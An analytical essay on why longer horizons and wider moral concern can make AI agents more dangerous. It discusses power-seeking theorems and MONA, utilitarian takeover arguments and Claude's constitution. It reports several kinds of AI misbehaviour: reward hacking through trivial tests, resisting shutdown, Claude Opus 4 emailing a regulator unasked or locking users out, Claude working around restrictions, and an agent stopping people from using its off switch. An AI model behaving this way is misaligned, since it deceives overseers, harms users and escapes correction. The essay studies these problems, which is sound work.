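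Dalrymple agrees that rewards for coding have brought out "a cheating personality". He thinks this happens because a less intelligent process is grading a more intelligent one. He proposes letting the models do more of the grading themselves, guided by a written description of good character. As evidence, he says Claude Opus 4.5, which had more training of this kind, is closer to goodness than OpenAI's o3, which had more training on tasks with checkable answers.

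But the two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. A model that grades itself may also approve of its own mistakes. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* is sympathetic to the optimists but points out that Claude's niceness doesn't address the worry that long training and self-reflection could produce a misaligned AI.

A fairer comparison would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one graded by itself and the other by fixed tests. Researchers would then give both copies new jobs in which they could cheat, with hidden checks that neither kind of grading had used. Dalrymple should expect the self-graded copy to cheat less, and to cheat even less after more rounds of training. If it only got better at earning high scores from its own grading, Christiano's worry would apply to self-grading too.

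## Can a wider view make an agent more harmful?

A wider view can make an agent more harmful, whether or not it cares about others. If it cares only about its own goal, it values money, influence and survival more when it looks further ahead, and other people may be in the way. If it cares about everyone, considering another group may give it another reason to sacrifice the people it already knew about.

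### Power as an investment

Suppose the indifferent factory owner dumps waste every year, earns 10 units from it and pays an annual fine of 5. For 30 units, he could buy enough influence over the legislature to get the fine repealed from next year on. With a discount factor of γ, repeal is worth 5γ/(1 − γ) to him. If γ is 0.8, that comes to 20, and he leaves the law alone. If γ is 0.95, it comes to 95, and he buys the influence. Greater patience, which made a delayed fine effective in the earlier example, here leads him to get the fine repealed.

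The owner would make the same calculation if he wanted the money for a children's hospital. Influence, money and staying alive are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, from the same 2012 paper that set out the orthogonality thesis, is that some intermediate aims will probably help an AI whatever its final goal is. The AI that wants to count the sand on Boracay, for example, can't finish if somebody turns it off. In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, Clark lists the usual intermediate aims as staying switched on, keeping its goals unchanged, acquiring resources and improving its own abilities.

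A longer horizon makes these aims more attractive because gaining power usually takes resources now and brings benefits later. For example, an AI that had to finish counting in ten minutes would not have time to buy the island.

### Counting possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, showed that power-seeking can arise from the layout of an agent's environment alone, although some researchers attribute the worry about it to projecting human ambition onto machines. The agent in the paper moves between states, such as squares on a board, and each state gives it a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. The paper defines the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged across many different goals it might have.

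A small example shows how the argument works. An agent can let someone switch it off, and then it stays off for good. Or it can stay on, pass through a junction, and settle permanently in one of three final states. Give every state a random reward between 0 and 1, including the state of being off. The chance that staying on is optimal is then

(1 − γ) · ½ + γ · ¾ = ½ + γ/4

The ½ is the average reward at the junction, and the ¾ is the average reward of the best of the three final states.

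| Discount factor γ | Share of possible reward functions for which staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| approaching 1 | 75% |

An agent with a γ of 0 looks only at its next reward, so it gets no benefit from the extra options. The more patient an agent is, the more the options matter. With nine final states instead of three, the share for a very patient agent would be 90%.

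Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one choice leads to a copy of every option another choice offers, plus others, it is the better choice under most reward functions. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down or destroy it have this structure.

The theorem counts the goals an agent could have, so the 75% is not a forecast that three in four AIs will resist being switched off. Designers choose an AI's goals rather than drawing them at random, though they may choose badly. If they give an agent its highest reward for being off when they ask, then being off is optimal at every γ.

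The theorem also concerns optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left its extension to trained systems for future work. Training reinforces whatever behaviour happened to earn reward, so it may produce a collection of habits with no plan for earning as much as possible. Turner has since written that he sometimes fantasises about retracting the paper, because people might use it to predict what training will produce.

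Power in this sense also doesn't always threaten other people. A family with savings has more options than a family without, and its neighbours are no worse off. The theorem describes a single agent and doesn't cover whose options shrink when the agent's grow. Concluding that an AI would be dangerous requires further assumptions that it plans well over a long period, cares too little about people, and could use something people control. All three are plausible for some future systems, and the theorem implies that such an AI wouldn't need any special appetite for power to be dangerous.

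### Shortening the horizon on purpose

If patience makes power worth having, designers could try building impatient agents. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a way to do this that still gets some long-term planning out of the agent. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They want to prevent reward hacking, the gaming of rewards that worries Christiano.

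Agents normally learn to maximise the sum of their discounted rewards:

reward now + γ · (reward next) + γ² · (reward after that) + …

An agent trained this way may learn to do something odd in the first step because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA sets γ to zero. To stop the agent from being useless at anything that takes more than one step, an overseer looks at each action and adds a reward for how helpful it seems likely to be later:

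reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The foresight then comes from the overseer, who has to judge the action before anyone sees its results. Judging it by its results would restore the incentive to manipulate them. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

In the simplest experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote tests that a correct program should pass, and earned a reward if the tests were valid, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote the program and earned a reward if the program passed the tests.

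Suppose a model earns 1 point for writing any valid tests and another if its program passes them. The program passes thorough tests 60% of the time and trivial ones every time. Ordinary training then gives an average of 1.6 points for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward from the second step doesn't count towards the first. If the overseer adds 0.8 points for thorough tests and 0.2 for trivial ones, the first step earns 1.8 or 1.2, and the model learns to write thorough tests.

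The real models behaved much like this in ten training runs with each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, which made them trivial to pass. It scored high in training, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had hidden from it. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did much better on the hidden tests.

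MONA doesn't narrow the agent's world model. The agent may understand that easy tests would help it later, but its training gives it no reason to act on that. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent has an incentive to influence the present state, the present reward and the overseer's approval, but nothing after that. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward.

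An agent trained with Farquhar and colleagues' method can still flatter its overseer, since flattery works in a single step. It will also miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this loss for systems far more capable than people, because such systems' mistakes could be disastrous. They didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited damage.

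### Beings who outnumber us

An agent that cares about everyone could also be dangerous, because a wider view may lead it to count others who gain at people's expense. Suppose an AI gives everyone a concern weight of 1. It is considering a plan that takes 10 units of welfare from each of the 8 billion people alive and gives a tenth of a unit to each of a trillion digital minds. If the AI counts only the people, the plan loses 80 billion units. If it also counts the digital minds, the plan has a net gain of 20 billion, so the AI goes ahead, even though it cares about people exactly as much as before.

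Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, bases a political argument on this possibility in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). He argues against total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. Philosophers have long objected to this view by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gets so much pleasure from resources that, under this view, everyone else ought to give it everything. AIs that can feel might be real utility monsters, since there could be huge numbers of them and each might get more pleasure from a watt of electricity than a person does. Utilitarianism would then recommend spending everything on them, even if no humans were left.

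Hendrycks says that many influential people at AI companies lean towards this view. Most of them might never endorse human extinction, but he thinks they would risk it if guaranteeing human survival meant giving up a vast amount of AI happiness. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in charge, a utilitarian engineer might still release an AI that could take over, believing that it would make better decisions.

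The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whom Hendrycks criticises, proposed a compromise in which AIs of this kind get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest. Hendrycks calls the humans' share a terrarium. It could still be large, since 0.01% of the stars in our galaxy is at least 10 million stars. Giving humans this share would reduce the AIs' total by almost nothing, so even someone only slightly unsure about utilitarianism would have a good reason to do it. Hendrycks answers that nobody can control the future so precisely. He is right, but the same uncertainty should also worry anyone who hoped to fill the galaxy with happy AIs.

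Others Hendrycks names had already responded to similar charges. Hendrycks says the blogger Matthew Adelstein wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), Adelstein had called extinction a serious risk that July, but argued that making AI go well involves much more than avoiding extinction. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, told Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse the movement with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says he isn't part of the movement.

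These replies are mostly about who believes what, but a utilitarian could also answer the argument itself. AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer, and an AI that seized power might not care about anyone's happiness, so a utilitarian should want humans to stay in charge at least until more is known. However, this answer protects people only while the facts are unclear, and it would fail if there were good evidence that AIs were blissful.

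Noahpinion's *The problem(s) with utilitarianism* discusses Adelstein's claim that insects matter more in total than human beings. A common estimate is that 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for each person. If an insect counted for a billionth as much as a person, insects together would still outweigh humanity. An agent, human or AI, that considers more of the beings that can suffer might therefore give people very little say in what happens.

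Hendrycks recommends Eigenism, a theory that weights each being's welfare by how closely connected it is to the person choosing. This rules out the takeover by happy AIs, and it matches how most people feel about their own children. But the people downstream of the factory are strangers to its owner, and if he therefore gives their welfare a weight of 0.1, he dumps the waste. People have appealed to impartiality to condemn many practices now agreed to be wrong, including slavery. A slave owner who weighted welfare by connection could have discounted the people he enslaved, because he felt little connection to them.

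### Consequences nobody can foresee

The trillion-minds calculation assumes that the AI knows what its plan will do. The philosopher James Lenman questioned this kind of assumption in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagined a bandit who raids a village in southern Germany around 100 BC and spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act can change who meets whom and which children are born, and so have enormous effects that nobody could predict. Lenman argued that if an act is right only when its total consequences are best, we have hardly any idea which acts are right.

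One reply is that unknown effects cancel out. The woman's descendants might as easily have included someone who prevented a war, so the bandit should ignore both possibilities and spare her. Hilary Greaves accepted something like this in *Cluelessness* (2016) for cases where we have no more reason to expect one distant effect than its opposite. She thought other cases were harder because we have reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. For example, saving children's lives might raise a country's population, or lower it if parents respond by having fewer children, and it is unclear which would be better in the long run.

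Suppose an act certainly saves one life, and centuries later also saves or costs a thousand. Let p be the chance that the distant effect is good. The expected number of lives saved is

1 + 1,000 · (2p − 1)

The answer is 1 if p is exactly 50%, which makes the act look worthwhile, but −1 if p is 49.9%. Nobody could justify choosing one of these probabilities over the other, yet the decision depends on which one is used.

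Discounting would make the decision easier. If the distant effect comes after 100 years and γ is 0.95 a year, the thousand lives count as about six, and the act is worthwhile unless p is below about 42%. This keeps an estimate that nobody can trust from settling the question, but it gives no reason to think a life in 100 years matters less.

Better forecasting should help an AI with some of the harder cases, such as the effect on population. It won't help much in predicting which children are born, since that can depend on a delay of a few seconds. The more dangerous mistake would be for an AI to settle on 49.9%, act on it, and treat the people who objected as short-sighted.

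### An assistant that wrote to the regulator

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests, describes a milder case of this confidence. In a May 2025 scenario, the model worked for a fictional drug company and could send email. The documents it was handling suggested that the company had hidden serious harm to patients in a clinical trial. The model emailed its evidence to the US drug regulator, though nobody had asked it to report anything.

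Anthropic found that one of its models, when given access to a computer's command line, would often take drastic action against users who seemed to be doing something terrible, such as locking them out or emailing journalists. The model wasn't acting entirely on its own initiative, because its instructions had told it to act boldly in line with its values and follow its conscience. Earlier models had also taken such action, but less readily.

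Many people would admire a human employee who reported such a fraud. Anthropic worried that the model might be wrong, because users could have given it incomplete or misleading information. When fraud is rare, even an accurate assistant can make mostly false reports. Suppose companies use the assistant for a million jobs, and one in 10,000 involves serious fraud. The assistant reports 99% of the frauds and wrongly reports one in a thousand honest jobs. It reports 99 frauds and about 1,000 honest jobs, so about ten of every eleven reports are false.

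More knowledge would help a great deal. If the assistant could check its suspicions well enough to cut false reports to one in 100,000 honest jobs, it would accuse only about 10 innocent users. A human employee can ask a colleague or wait a week to see whether the missing file turns up. Because the model had broad concern for patients but saw only what was in the scenario, the case is a better argument against acting boldly on a narrow view than against taking a wide one.

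### Good citizens

One response is to let AI act on concern for others, but only in modest ways. The research group Forethought argues for this in *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, comparing a good AI to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it will delay his delivery. An AI designing a housing estate could mention a flood risk nobody asked about, and one giving financial advice could suggest leaving money to charity. Forethought expects AI systems to advise governments and run research laboratories, where many small acts like these could add up to fewer wars and safer technology.

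Forethought recognises that an AI with a goal such as human flourishing might seize power to achieve it. It therefore prefers virtues and simple rules, such as "flag large risks", to goals that an AI could pursue in every situation. It wants these virtues and rules to apply only in suitable contexts and to rank below honesty and human control. It also suggests giving prosocial behaviour less long-horizon training than ordinary helpfulness, an idea close to the one behind MONA. Forethought thinks companies should publish whatever they instil and avoid controversial causes, so that "prosocial" doesn't come to mean whatever suits the company.

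Even with these limits, an AI trained to care about society could sabotage research on controlling AI and say that it thought the research was dangerous. People might then fail to recognize that something had gone badly wrong. Forethought proposes forbidding sabotage and deception outright, and perhaps keeping prosocial traits out of the systems that companies use to build new AI.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to train an AI to show concern only within intended limits. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code led it to praise dictators, and good traits may spread as unpredictably as bad ones. A company that trained an AI to mention flood risks might get one that also lectures its users or emails the regulator. Forethought can cite the same evidence in its defence, because an AI trained only to obey might generalise in a worse direction. Forethought suggests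 that such an AI might take on the character of a sociopath who will do anything for a client and doesn't mind who gets hurt.

### A conscience with a supervisor

Anthropic tries to combine concern with restraint in Claude's constitution. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) reports that the company announced the 84-page document in January 2026 and trains Claude on it to develop good judgement instead of following a fixed list of rules. The constitution's main author is the philosopher Amanda Askell, whom Hendrycks mentions among people with ties to effective altruism. She says in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) that models should be good in the way we teach people to be good, and that, for now, they need to be very responsive to human oversight.

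The constitution asks Claude to consider everyone its actions may affect, including people who aren't its users. Claude should weigh how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect, and whether they have agreed to the risk. If Claude concludes that something is wrong, it should strongly prefer raising the matter or refusing to continue over intervening on its own. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude often lacks the full context, can't easily check what people tell it, may be the target of deception, and runs in so many copies that one mistake can happen thousands of times.

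Anthropic says that whistleblowing to outsiders about severe misconduct without permission could be justified in principle. For now it wants Claude to treat this as basically ruled out, because Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and society has no arrangements for reports from AIs. In the example of the million jobs, this rule prevents false accusations against about 1,000 innocent users and leaves 99 frauds unreported to anyone outside. That is the better result if a missed fraud does less than about ten times as much harm as a false accusation. But a false accusation might get someone fired, while a hidden danger in a drug might kill hundreds of people. Raising concerns inside the company would catch some frauds without a public accusation, but not those committed by the people in charge.

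The strongest objection to the constitution is that the restraint it requires of Claude also protects bad supervisors. Anthropic accepts this drawback as long as nobody can verify a model's values. A more practical objection is that a document can't ensure the conduct it describes. In 2026, Claude sometimes worked around restrictions when it should have stopped.

### Protecting what people can do

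Another way to limit benevolence is to have the AI avoid deciding what is good for people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an agent that tries to keep people able to achieve whatever they might want. It doesn't try to find out what they do want, since preferences change and are hard to infer. For each person, it estimates the probability V of reaching each of many possible goals, then combines these into a measure of power:

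W = log₂ Σ V²

Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has a power of 1 bit, and someone who can choose between eight has 3 bits. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes between them, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, whose logarithm is 0. The agent therefore has a reason to make people's options reliable, which it can do by keeping its promises and explaining how it works. Because each V lies between 0 and 1, nobody can become a utility monster by wanting something very intensely.

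The agent then adds up −2^(−W) for everyone. This strongly favours people with little power. Raising one person from 1 bit to 2 adds 0.25 to the total, while raising another from 10 bits to 20 adds only about 0.001. The agent will never take away one person's last choice between two options (1 bit) to benefit someone who already has at least 1 bit. If two people have 1 bit each, the total is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If one falls to zero, that person alone contributes −1, and the other's contribution is always negative, so the total stays below −1 however much the other gains.

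The planner with the trillion digital minds has no such protection for the people who lose out. Heitzig and Potham's agent also looks far ahead, but its objective discourages it from trading too much of people's power now for more later. They designed it to favor better actions without always choosing the best one, because an agent that fully optimizes a slightly wrong objective can do great damage.

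A person's power isn't the same as their welfare. The formula counts the ability to poison a neighbour as an option like any other, although it also counts what the neighbour would lose. People sometimes want fewer options, as when a gambler asks a casino to turn him away. The formula also covers only the people the designers include, so it gives no weight to the insects.

The most serious objection is instrumental convergence. An AI that protects human power over the long term can do so only while it is running, and Heitzig and Potham expect it to protect both itself and people from harm. They also want it to follow orders and accept correction. People's ability to switch the AI off is part of their power, so the formula gives the AI some reason to leave the off switch alone. But if the AI expected people to lose many other options once it was off, it would also have a reason to stop them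 from using the switch.
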